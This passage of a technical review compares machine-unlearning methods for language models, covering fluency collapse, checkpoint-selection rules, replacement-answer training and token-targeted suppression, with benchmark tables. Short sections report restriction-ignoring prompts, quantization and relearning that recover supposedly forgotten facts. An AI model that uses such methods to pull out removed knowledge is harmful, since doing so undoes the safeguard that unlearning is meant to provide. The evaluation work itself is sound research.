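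They keep the default because it holds up better under repeated requests. When Llama-2-7B had to forget four sets of news articles in a row, its score on retained questions fell from 0.473 after the first request to 0.061 after the fourth at a strength of 0.3, but only from 0.423 to 0.410 at the default of 1. A setting that produces good text after one request may badly damage the model after three, though the experiment measured retained knowledge and not fluency.

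The damage seems limited to the forget prompts. At the default strength, scores on 13 measures of general ability, including written maths solutions and code, were at most 0.037 below those of SimNPO alone.

### Size of the forget set

Utility usually falls as the forget set grows. *MUSE* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books, tested four forget sets of news articles from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and utility was lowest with the largest. Zhou and colleagues also found that methods based on preference optimization, such as NPO, become much less effective as the forget set grows.

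Part of this effect may come from the number of training steps. At a fixed batch size, an epoch over 3.3 million tokens has about four times as many steps as one over 0.8 million, and ten epochs on 20 TOFU authors have about ten times as many as ten epochs on two. An experimenter who always trains for ten epochs therefore changes both the set size and the training length. Training on sets of different sizes for the same number of steps and comparing the fluency of the results could separate the two effects.

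The size of the forget set also matters because a larger set covers more of the wording that retained text uses. The TOFU experiments with NPO suggest that a heavier retain loss can compensate. With 100 authors to forget, forget quality was only about 0.001 when the forget and retain losses had equal weights, but it rose above 0.05 with a retain weight of 5.

### Rules for choosing a checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest forget quality can hide a later collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* plots its main comparison this way, although it also shows the full curves. Under this rule, gradient ascent on two authors appears as it was at step six, before it collapsed. The rule also requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The checkpoint that forgets best can itself be badly broken. Among the smoothed models based on OPT-2.7B, selecting the smallest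 forget gap could have picked the one with a perplexity of 6 × 10⁷².

Training for a fixed number of epochs is simpler than early stopping, and Tang and Khanna used ten epochs for their main results. On two TOFU authors, ten epochs take gradient ascent at least four steps past its peak, which makes the method look worse than it would with early stopping. A short limit can hide a collapse. In Dong and colleagues' test on the small GPT-Neo model, NPO's text collapsed only in the second epoch, so anyone who had stopped after one would have reported that NPO kept the model fluent.

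The MUSE benchmark uses a stopping rule based on utility, measured by how closely the model's answers to questions about the retained text match the correct ones. Training stops at the first epoch where utility drops below the retrained model's, or at the tenth if it never does. *SEPS* (2025) applied the same rule with the same learning rate and batch size.

| Model | Utility, news | Utility, books |
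|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 55.2 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model (the threshold) | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 40.5 | 22.8 |

The rule selects the first checkpoint after the damage, and gradient ascent can make a model collapse within a single epoch. On a smaller set of the news articles, *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) saved ten checkpoints for every method except gradient ascent, which already performed poorly after the first epoch.

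On the news articles, the original model's utility is only 0.2 points above the threshold, so almost any drop ends the training. On the books, its utility is already 7.6 points below the threshold, so the rule stops every method after one epoch unless that epoch raises utility above 74.5. The results on the books may therefore mostly reflect how much damage each method does in its first epoch.

The rule can also miss broken text, because a model that loops only on forget prompts keeps its utility and so trains for all ten epochs. In the published results, the two collapsed models also reproduced nothing from the forget set, which counts as perfect removal.

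Published results for the same method can differ widely. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that gradient ascent with either of the usual retain terms left the model with almost no utility on the news articles, whereas the original MUSE utility scores were 27.3 and 44.8. The most likely explanation is a difference in tuning or stopping point.

The aim of matched utility is to compare methods at the same level of retained knowledge. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does this after training, by taking a weighted average of the model's parameters before and after unlearning. Giving more weight to the original parameters undoes more of the unlearning. The experimenter adjusts the weight until the score on retained data is about the same for every method, then compares how much each has forgotten.

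Suppose the original model scores 0.60 on retained data. Model A still scores 0.60 after unlearning but answers every forget prompt with "at at at", so its score on the forgotten material is 0.02. Model B gives fluent wrong answers but scores only 0.52 on retained data. Moving B back towards the original model until its retained score reaches 0.60 might raise its score on the forgotten material from 0.10 to 0.25. Model A needs no such correction, so it wins the comparison with the lower score on the forgotten material.

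Other rules combine retention and forgetting in one number. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, subtracts the average score on the forget set from the average score on the retain set and picks the epoch with the largest difference. The averages include a measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer. If two checkpoints both score 0.60 on the retain set, the rule selects one that writes gibberish and scores 0.05 on the forget set over one that writes plausible wrong sentences and scores 0.25.

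Dorna and colleagues tune with the harmonic mean of their utility score and a memorization score, which is higher when the model reproduces less. They advise against selecting on measures that need a retrained model. Their utility score includes fluency on forget prompts, so gibberish lowers the result, but perhaps not by enough. For example, a model that lost about a third of its fluency could have a utility score of 0.79. With a memorization score of 0.95, its combined score would be 0.86. The retrained model in their comparison has a utility score of 0.99 but a memorization score of only 0.31, probably because a fluent guess still shares words with the true answer. Its combined score would be 0.47, so tuning this way would favor the damaged model over the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

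Requiring a minimum level of coherence would prevent some of these choices. The experimenter would discard every checkpoint whose answers to forget prompts fall below a set P(clean), then choose the one that forgets best from the rest. In the CLReg sweep, setting the minimum at SimNPO's own 0.868 would select a strength of 0.3 instead of 1. Also capping the 4-gram share at SimNPO's 5.6% would rule out 0.3 as well, so the limits need some tolerance.

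## Training the model toward a replacement answer

Experimenters can use a minimum coherence score to reject a broken model, but not to repair it. Other methods try to prevent the damage by training the model to write something else in place of the forgotten answer. The experimenter pairs each forget prompt with a fluent replacement and uses ordinary training to raise the probability of that replacement.

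For a replacement answer $y'$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$, which can't fall below 0. As in ordinary training, the gradient on each replacement token shrinks as the model learns that token. Each step also lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The forgotten token is usually the most probable one at the start, so its logit falls fastest. The table applies this rule to the Carmen Montenegro example, with "novels" as the replacement for "fiction" and a step size of 1.

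| Step | fiction | novels | romance | running | Push on "novels" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 11% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 52% | 40% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 18% | 77% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4.5% | 93% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.07 |

After ten steps, "running" is less likely than it was at the start, and the training updates have become very small, whereas gradient ascent was still making full-strength updates. But the old answer, "fiction", keeps a probability of 4.5%, compared with 0.01% after ten steps of gradient ascent. Because the updates shrink, training toward a replacement protects the model's language but removes the old answer less thoroughly.

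### A fixed refusal

The simplest replacement is "I don't know". Yuan and colleagues relabelled each forget question with a random choice from the hundred refusal phrases that come with TOFU, and trained on

$$\mathcal{L}_{IDK} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\; y'\sim D_{IDK}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big],$$

where $D_{IDK}$ is the list of phrases. They also tested a version based on direct preference optimization, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the forgotten answer as the rejected one.

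The model could already write sentences like "I don't know" before unlearning, so it has little new language to learn. This is probably why training toward such answers produced the most readable text in the experiment by Cai and colleagues.

Yuan and colleagues also found that this training has little effect on the probability of the original answers. They averaged the probability of each token in an answer, given the correct tokens before it. Suppose an original answer has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 99%. A model that has learned to open with a refusal may give the first token only 1% but still give the other 39 tokens 99%. The average then falls by about 2.5 percentage points. Someone who gets the model past the first token may still be able to extract the rest of the answer.

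### Generic and plausible substitutes

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, trained a model to produce generic text in place of the content of the Harry Potter books. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books and used it to find the words that the books make more likely. They then trained the original model toward ordinary alternatives to those words and to the names in the books. For example, a passage about Hogwarts might become one about a boarding school.

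The resulting model writes fluently but retains much of its knowledge of the books. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) tested the published model, based on Llama-2-7B Chat, on four-option multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter. It answered 58.6% correctly, compared with 66.4% before unlearning and 25% for guessing. Its text was about as predictable to a separate model as the original's, with a perplexity of 3.4 against 3.6. Gandikota and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, but they note that an earlier evaluation by another group reached the same conclusion.

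A replacement can also be a specific false answer. Alternate preference optimization, or AltPO, which Mekala and colleagues proposed in 2024, pairs plausible alternative answers with a negative term that pushes the original answer down. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the simplest loss of this type is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big),$$

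where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Only the gap between the two answers counts. Suppose the alternative starts with a log-probability of −40 and the original with −10. If training moves them to −45 and −60, the loss drops from 30 to almost 0, although the fluent alternative is now less likely than before. The negative term can therefore bring back some of the trouble that the replacement was supposed to avoid, unless another term holds the alternative up.

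*Decouple to Forget* uses a loss of this type but changes as little of the answer as possible:

1. A language model breaks the original answer into separate facts.
2. A checker finds the smallest set of facts that must go so that the answer no longer discloses anything sensitive.
3. The model being unlearned writes a new answer from the facts that are left. The experimenters discard any answer with a claim that those facts don't support.
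4. Training teaches the model to prefer the new answer to the original, with extra weight on the words that differ.

Two additional terms, an ordinary training loss and a KL penalty, protect performance on the retain set. On KnowUnDo, this method made the model forget 92% of the targeted facts and keep 88% of the others. The version of direct preference optimization in the same comparison made it forget 70% and keep 66%.

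### Vague but relevant answers

*ReLearn* avoids both refusals and false details. Its answers stay on the topic and leave out anything specific. For a question about contacting Isabella Marquez, the training answer is that people can reach her through "conventional electronic communication channels". DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, prepares the data:

1. It writes four variants of each forget question. One changes the wording, one adds a situation, one adds noise, and one changes the logic, for example by asking for the parts of an email address instead of the address.
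2. For each variant, it writes an answer that fits the question but contains none of the original private details and no new ones.
3. It checks each answer against a list of safety criteria, reasoning step by step, and rewrites those that fail.
4. It splits the answers into sentence beginnings and endings, so that the model learns more than the question-and-answer format.

The experimenters then add an equal amount of general material from two public collections of questions and chatbot instructions. The loss has three parts with equal weights:

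$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_f \cup D_g}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{new answers and general data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{retain set}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0})\big]}_{\text{closeness to the original}}$$

Here $\tilde D_f$ is the rewritten forget set, $D_g$ the general data, $D_r$ the retain set and $\theta_0$ the original model. No term of the loss can fall below 0, and none contains the forgotten answer. That answer becomes less likely only because the replacement answer becomes more likely.

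Llama-2 forgot 88% of the targeted facts on KnowUnDo and 81% on TOFU after ReLearn, compared with 99% and 100% after NPO with retain training. The measure counts an answer as forgotten if it contradicts the reference or mentions too few of its key names and details, so NPO's broken answers easily qualify. Both people and GPT-4o judged that ReLearn's answers stayed fluent.

The analysis of the ReLearn model's layers also suggests that it still understands the question. On the prompt about Carlos Rivera's mailing address, the NPO model got stuck on "at", while the ReLearn model's middle and later layers favoured "located", "address" and "Carlos", but not the street or city.

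### Erasure of Language Memory

Gandikota and colleagues use the model itself to determine the replacement answer. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains the model to continue a text about the unwanted topic as someone without expertise would. CUT, an earlier method by Li and colleagues, used the same contrast between novice and expert to steer internal activations, whereas ELM applies it to the predicted words.

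For each text on the topic, the original model predicts the next token three times: without any introduction, with an introduction that attributes the text to an expert ($c_-$), and with one that attributes it to a novice ($c_+$). ELM combines the predictions into a target:

$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

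The exponent $\eta$ controls how far the target moves from the model's original probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "Harry's owl is called", and the model gives "Hedwig" 80%, "Snowy" 15% and "Max" 5%. With the expert introduction, the probabilities are 90%, 7% and 3%, and with the novice introduction, they are 30%, 50% and 20%. For $\eta = 1$, the target gives "Hedwig" 16%, "Snowy" 64% and "Max" 20%. For $\eta = 2$, "Hedwig" falls below 1%.

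The remaining names are sensible because the novice's guesses are sensible. The formula is riskier for rare tokens, because it divides by the expert's probability. For example, a nonsense token with a probability of 0.1% in the original prediction, 0.2% for the novice and 0.01% for the expert would rise to about 4% at $\eta = 2$. This may be one reason ELM's text sometimes lacks coherence, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to a change in the probabilities that may be too aggressive.

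The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

The erase term trains the model to match the target on texts about the topic, and the retain term trains it to match its original predictions on other texts. For the fluency term, the original model continues a forget prompt by sampling from the modified probabilities, and the new model learns to predict that continuation token by token. This trains the new model on text like its own output, where one bad token can lead to the next, whereas the erase term uses only documents that people wrote. Training changes only small matrices added to the early layers.

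Gandikota and colleagues measured fluency by giving each unlearned model WMDP questions, letting it generate up to 500 tokens, and scoring the text with Llama-3.1 8B. They call this score reverse perplexity.

| Model | Perplexity before | After RMU | After ELM | Biosecurity accuracy after RMU | After ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 | 30.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 49.4% | 33.3% |
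| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 46.2% | 32.2% |

Gandikota and colleagues claim that ELM produces more fluent text than RMU, and their results on Zephyr support this. On both Llama models, however, RMU's text has the lower perplexity. That comparison is not quite fair to ELM, because RMU removed much less of the biosecurity knowledge from those models. RMU's lower perplexity also doesn't show that its text is good, since a separate scoring model gives repetitive loops a low perplexity too. ELM's perplexity of 4.5 on Llama-3 8B, half that of the intact model, may also reflect repetition rather than fluency.

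Their test of the separate loss terms on Zephyr is stronger evidence that fluency needs explicit training, at least in small models. Without the fluency term, perplexity rose from 11.0 to 29.8 and the model wrote gibberish about the erased topic. When they trained on random Wikipedia text instead of the generated continuations, perplexity was 13.1, but the answers were unrelated to the question. Asked about the genomes of two virus families, that model replied that it did not want to discuss abortion. The model trained with the full method gave a readable but meaningless answer, suggesting that one family was perhaps "alpha dominant".

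The fluency term made little difference in larger models. Perplexity was 4.8 with the term and 5.1 without it for Qwen2.5-32B, and 4.8 and 4.3 for Llama-3 70B. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models separate the novice from the expert more precisely.

### JensUn and JensUn++

A model trained on readable replacement answers can still produce unreadable output. Peleg and colleagues tested JensUn, the "No idea" method that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, and found that the trained models often answered forget questions by repeating "No" or by starting with "No" and drifting into unrelated words.

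JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence as its loss, which compares two probability distributions by measuring how far each is from their average. The divergence is bounded between 0 and $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Its gradient is also small early in training. If the refusal's first token has a probability of 1%, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of about 0.02, compared with 0.99 in ordinary cross-entropy training.

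JensUn++, the successor by Peleg and colleagues, keeps this divergence for both the forget and the retain examples and changes most of the rest:

- **The refusal.** Peleg and colleagues asked each model about things it could not know, such as the currency of the invented country Thalvoria, and used its own way of declining. For Llama they added one word in front, which gave "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."
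- **The weight of each token.** The first token gets half the total weight, because a wrong first token sends the whole answer in another direction.
- **Refusing in mid-answer.** In half of the cases, the training text starts with the refusal. In the other half, it starts with part of the original answer and then switches to the refusal. At every position before the switch, the target is the first word of the refusal.
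- **Balance.** To keep the forget loss from dominating early in training, JensUn++ scales the forget gradient to the size of the retain gradient. If it is ten times as large, the method multiplies it by 0.1.

Each model was made to forget four topics, either one after another or all at once. The table shows how many answers to questions about those topics a judge model classified as gibberish.

| Model | Order | Before unlearning | JensUn | JensUn++ |
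|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | One after another | 0.4% | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | One after another | 0.2% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All at once | 0.4% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | All at once | 0.2% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | All at once | 0.7% | 88.6% | 0.1% |

Peleg and colleagues also checked the judge. Fourteen people classified 278 of the answers, and they disagreed with the judge on only four. The difference is too large for scoring errors to explain.

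The cause of the improvement is less clear. Peleg and colleagues removed the balancing, the switch in mid-answer, the extra targets before the switch, and the pairing of forget and retain questions, one at a time, and gibberish never exceeded 0.1%. They also tried other openings for the refusal, which produced no gibberish. They did not test JensUn++ with "No idea" as its target, or without the extra weight on the first token. The main improvement may be that the target is a complete sentence the model would write anyway. A two-word phrase gives the model very little practice at finishing an answer, so a strong push toward "No" could easily produce a second "No".

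### The price of a fluent answer

ReLearn used about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens from DeepSeek-V3 to prepare its data for KnowUnDo, and data preparation and training together took 240 minutes. *ReLearn* lists this as an obstacle to larger uses. *Decouple to Forget* defends its two language-model calls per forget example by noting that they happen only once, run in parallel and can be cached. The number of calls also grows in proportion to the forget set, and Maini and colleagues require no better scaling from an unlearning method. Refusal training needs almost no new answers, but JensUn++ depends on carefully matched retain data, with 425 to 450 training examples per topic.

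**Over-refusal.** A model that learns to decline questions about some people tends to decline questions about others. When Yuan and colleagues used "I don't know" training in their experiment with 20 real people, model utility on other people fell from 0.61 to 0, even though they also trained on a retain set. Model utility falls to 0 if any one of its component measures does, and the model's general knowledge survived much better. But the model answered hardly any questions about the people it should have remembered.

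They explain this by what the usual retain loss leaves out. It keeps the correct answer to a retained question likely but contains no term against the refusal, which becomes more likely on similar questions too. Their answer preservation loss compares the two directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AP} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

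Here $x$ is a retained question, $y$ its correct answer and $y'$ a refusal. With $\beta = 1$, the weight on the gradient is about 0.01 when the answer is 100 times as likely as the refusal, 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.99 when the refusal is 100 times as likely. The loss therefore protects the correct answer more strongly as the refusal becomes more likely. With this loss, utility on other people was 0.53. The TriviaQA score was 0.34, better than the 0.25 from plain "I don't know" training but well below the original model's 0.51.

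The loss also needs enough retained examples. When Yuan and colleagues unlearned 90% of the TOFU authors in batches, utility fell to nearly 0 in the last few rounds, mainly on general knowledge. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set largely prevented this.

JensUn++ depends more on which retain questions are used. With a narrow retain set, it refused to give the year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight, and its accuracy on such closely related facts dropped from 44% to 0%. With the full SUITE data, its accuracy on them was 36%. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that these nearest facts remain the weak point.

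**Invented facts.** Plausible alternatives are false by design, and Yuan and colleagues wanted unlearned models to avoid such answers. TOFU's retrained model also invents most of its answers to forget questions. That is a good defence of false answers about an imaginary author, but a real person gains nothing from knowing that a retrained model would have made something up too. *Decouple to Forget* and ReLearn reduce the risk by checking every training answer, and a refusal avoids it completely.

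**Knowledge that stays in the model.** The most serious objection is that training toward a replacement may hide the old answer without removing it. In one test of JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues placed the refusal only at the start of the answer. The training loss fell below one in a million, yet the model still gave 48% of the facts about the Challenger disaster in response to at least one form of question. When they also placed refusals mid-answer, the share was 0%. The 48% result is consistent with the small change in the original answers' probability after "I don't know" training.

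Defenders of replacement training have evidence that it changes more than the model's outputs. Gandikota and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of the Zephyr model after unlearning with ELM, and at every layer the classifiers did little better than chance on WMDP questions. An automated search for attack strings also failed after 5,000 steps, and the model answered one such attack with a description of a Japanese band.

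*ReLearn* also reports that storing the model's parameters at lower numerical precision lowered the forget rate by 9.7% after gradient ascent and 18.2% after NPO, but raised it by 1.4% after ReLearn. A prompt designed to make the model ignore its restrictions lowered the rate by 5.0% after gradient ascent and 9.1% after NPO, but raised it by 6.9% after ReLearn.

As a harder test, Peleg and colleagues trained the unlearned models again on only the retain questions, which contain none of the forgotten facts. The share of forgotten facts that the Llama model revealed rose from 8% to 11% for the version unlearned with JensUn++, from 8% to 18% for JensUn, and from 35% to 51% for NPO. On Ministral, however, the share rose from 0% to 23% for JensUn++, so unlearning had not removed all of the knowledge.

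*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used the forget set for this further training, on a Llama 2 model that had unlearned TOFU authors. The model quickly recovered the answers after "I don't know" training, and also after gradient ascent and NPO. So the methods that damage the model's text leave the knowledge in place too, just as replacement answers do.

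## Suppressing only the tokens that carry the fact

A replacement answer changes a whole sentence to remove one fact. Other methods leave the sentence alone and act only on the few words that hold the fact. The example below is an answer in the style of TOFU, with those words in bold:

> Carmen Montenegro is best known for her work in the genre of **historical fiction**.

The bold words are factual tokens, which carry the information the model should lose. The other twelve are function tokens, which hold the sentence together and don't reveal that information. The author's name counts as a function token here because the question already contains it. If the question asked which author was born on a certain date, the name would be a factual token.

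Gradient ascent on the whole answer lowers the probability of all fourteen words. Most of the training therefore teaches the model to avoid phrases such as "is best known for", which it needs to describe every other author.

Predictable tokens are common in real forget sets too. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tokens in the forget answers that a model predicts correctly given the preceding words. A Llama-2-7B retrained without the ten forgotten TOFU authors still got 67% right, and a Llama-3.1-8B retrained the same way got 62%, so suppressing these tokens mostly removes ordinary language.

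### A formal target

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* turns the distinction into two conditions. Let $p_0$ be the original model's probabilities and $p$ the changed model's, with $x$ for the question, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. At every factual position, the fact must become improbable:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \epsilon_F$$

The threshold $\epsilon_F$ should be roughly the chance of guessing right among plausible answers, so about 5% if there are 20 plausible genres. At every function position, the loss may rise only by a set tolerance $\delta_G$:

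$$-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le -\log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \delta_G$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, a function token's probability may fall by about a tenth, for example from 90% to 81%. For a whole answer, the condition applies to the average over its function tokens. If eleven of the twelve function tokens in the example kept the same probability, the twelfth could fall from 90% to 27%.

Neither NPO's loss nor the two conditions specify what the model should write in place of the fact, so a model can meet both conditions and still write broken text. The conditions also test each function token only after the original words, so they don't apply to the rest of a sentence once the model has written something different.

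### Labelling the words with another model

Zhou and colleagues use a second model to separate the two kinds of token before unlearning starts. Their method, targeted preference optimization (TPO), works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads each forget question and answer and lists the words that directly answer the question. Its instructions exclude the author's name unless the question asks for it.
2. Where the texts are too long for GPT-4o, DistilBERT does the labelling. It hides one word at a time and tries to guess it from the rest. If the guess is right, the word counts as a function word, and otherwise as a factual one.
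3. Training lowers the logits of the factual tokens and trains the model normally on the function tokens.

If $d$ is the average drop in the factual tokens' logits since the start, the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta d}\big) - \log p(\text{function tokens}).$$

The push on the factual tokens weakens as their logits fall. With $\beta = 0.32$, the value that worked best for unlearning ten authors on Llama-2-7B, the push falls to 8% of its initial strength once a token's logit has dropped by 10.

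NPO can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of other tokens, but this loss acts on the token's own logit. The probabilities of the other tokens should therefore stay in roughly the same proportions to each other, to the extent that a real network can change one logit without changing the rest.

The table shows results for forgetting ten TOFU authors with Llama-2-7B and no retain loss. The original model's utility was 0.76.

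| Method | Forget quality, whole answer | Forget quality, factual words only | Utility, whole answer | Utility, factual words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| TPO | – | 0.96 | – | 0.67 |

Restricting NPO to the factual words barely helped. The model's loss on the function words still rose, although the objective no longer included them, presumably because both kinds of word depend on the same parameters. Adding ordinary training on the function words kept that loss low and slowed the decline in utility.

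Zhou and colleagues report no fluency score, so the table can't show whether TPO's sentences about the forgotten authors were readable.

### Smoothing the model's attention

Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU), the method for which the two formal conditions were written, needs no labels. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model gathers information from earlier tokens. At each position, the model scores the earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' internal vectors. ASU makes these weights more even:

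1. Copy the original model and divide all its attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1.
2. Run the forget answers through this copy and record its predictions at every position.
3. Train the real model to match those predictions on the forget set, with a retain loss on other data.

Suppose the scores for four earlier tokens are 4, 2, 1 and 0. The weights are normally 83%, 11%, 4% and 1.5%. At a temperature of 2.3, they become 54%, 22%, 15% and 9%. If the first token is the author's name, the copy relies on the name much less when it predicts the fact. Predicting "of" after "genre" needs little information beyond the word "genre", so that prediction should suffer less.

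In TOFU answers labeled by GPT-4o, raising the temperature increased the loss on factual tokens far more sharply than on function tokens. Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 had a similar effect, and unlearning with that partly smoothed copy of the model scored almost as well as unlearning with a copy smoothed at every layer.

Their proof that some temperatures meet both formal conditions has a gap. It shows that forgetting holds above one temperature and fluency below another, but the two ranges overlap only if the first temperature is lower than the second. The assumptions make this plausible but don't guarantee it. The temperature has to be high enough for the fact that is hardest to suppress and low enough for the most sensitive function token, so the overlap should shrink as the forget set grows. The proof also guarantees only that the fact's probability falls below one half, which is a much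 weaker guarantee than reducing it to the level of a random guess.

The experimenters found that temperatures between about 2 and 3 were usable and that values above 4 almost always produced gibberish. They chose 2.3 for all three TOFU tasks.

Their fluency measure is token entropy, which is low when an answer repeats itself. The table gives the averages for Llama-2-7B-Chat on forget prompts. All methods except the last use ordinary training on the retain set.

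| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Entropy maximization over the whole answer | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| ASU | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| "I don't know" training with answer preservation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

ASU produced much less repetitive text than NPO when the model had to forget 10 or 20 authors, but more when it had to forget only two. Entropy maximization's low scores indicate repetitive text, even though the method is designed to spread probability evenly across tokens. This is probably because decoding kept choosing whichever token led by a small margin.

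Token entropy can't detect random tokens, so ASU's scores rule out loops but don't show that the text is readable. The published samples support its readability. When asked to name an author born in Astana in 1952, the ASU models replied in a full sentence with the invented name Yevgeny Grinch. The model trained with gradient ascent and a KL penalty repeated "running", as other Llama-2 models had done when asked about Raven Marais. Since this question concerned a different author, the word probably comes from the model rather than the question.

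Results were less consistent in a test of unlearning facts about real people with Llama-3-8B. Token entropy on forget prompts was 0.90 before unlearning and 0.66 to 0.68 after NPO. After ASU it was 0.91 with a KL penalty on the retain set but 0.74 with ordinary retain training.

### Learning the weights during unlearning

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, use the retain set to decide which tokens are factual. If the model can forget a token without getting worse on the retain set, the token is probably specific to the forget set. If forgetting it hurts retained text, as it would for "of" or "known", the token is part of ordinary language. They define the conflict of token $i$ as

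$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta\big[R(\theta) - R^* + \ell_f^i(\theta) - \ell_f^{\min}\big],$$

where $R$ is the retain loss, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_f^i$ the forget loss on the token and $\ell_f^{\min}$ the lowest value that loss can take. Computing this directly would require a separate optimization of the whole model for every token. Their method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns the weights alongside the model instead:

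1. A small scorer multiplies the model's internal vector for each token by a learned vector and converts the result into a weight between 0 and 1. All weights start at 0.5.
2. The forget loss on each token counts in proportion to its weight.
3. One penalty pushes the weights toward 0 or 1. Another keeps their average near a chosen budget $\rho$, because otherwise the scorer could simply give every token the same weight.
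4. Training alternates between updating the scorer and updating the model.

Yüce and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this objective selects only factual tokens, provided that conflict cleanly separates factual tokens from ordinary ones and the budget is no larger than the true share of factual tokens. The budget is hard to set in practice because nobody knows that share in advance. In the Carmen Montenegro sentence it is 2 in 14, or 14%, so a budget of 30% would make the method select about four words, two of them ordinary language.

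Separation may also fail when the retain set contains a very similar fact. If it describes another writer of historical fiction in nearly the same words, suppressing "historical" for Montenegro could raise the retain loss.

*Learning What to Forget* reports that ATWU improved the trade-off between forgetting and retention on TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark about real people and things, compared with methods that weight all tokens equally. Its weights also matched the true factual words better than those of earlier methods. Neither of these main claims concerns whether the answers are readable.

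### Raising entropy only where the fact begins

To spare the function tokens, Zhai and colleagues confine entropy maximization to a few positions and a few candidate words. Their method, Prefix-Aware Localized Unlearning (PALU), has four steps:

1. Label the factual words with GPT-4 or DistilBERT, as in TPO.
2. In each run of factual words, select only the first few tokens.
3. At those positions, take the $K$ tokens that the original model considered most likely, and push their logits toward one common value $c$.
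4. At function tokens, penalize any departure from the original model's predictions. The remaining factual tokens get no loss.

For a selected position, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K}(z_i - c)^2.$$

In the four-token example with $K = 3$ and $c = 2$, "fiction", "novels" and "romance" each end up with 32%, and "running" has 4%. Flattening all four tokens would have given "running" 25%. But the result depends on $c$. With $c = -2$, the three sensible words would have about 10% each and "running" 71%. With a real vocabulary, a very low $c$ would shift most of the probability to thousands of unsuitable tokens, and sampling would produce gibberish again.

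Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on forgetting ten TOFU authors. Their fluency score follows Mekala and colleagues' work on AltPO and is probably the gibberish classifier's score.

| Method | Fluency, Llama-2-7B | Fluency, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Retrained model | 0.889 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.233 | 0.801 |
| NPO | 0.812 | 0.853 |
| SimNPO | 0.909 | 0.863 |
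| Entesari and colleagues' flattening of the whole answer | 0.483 | 0.811 |
| TPO | 0.793 | 0.857 |
| PALU | 0.812 | 0.866 |

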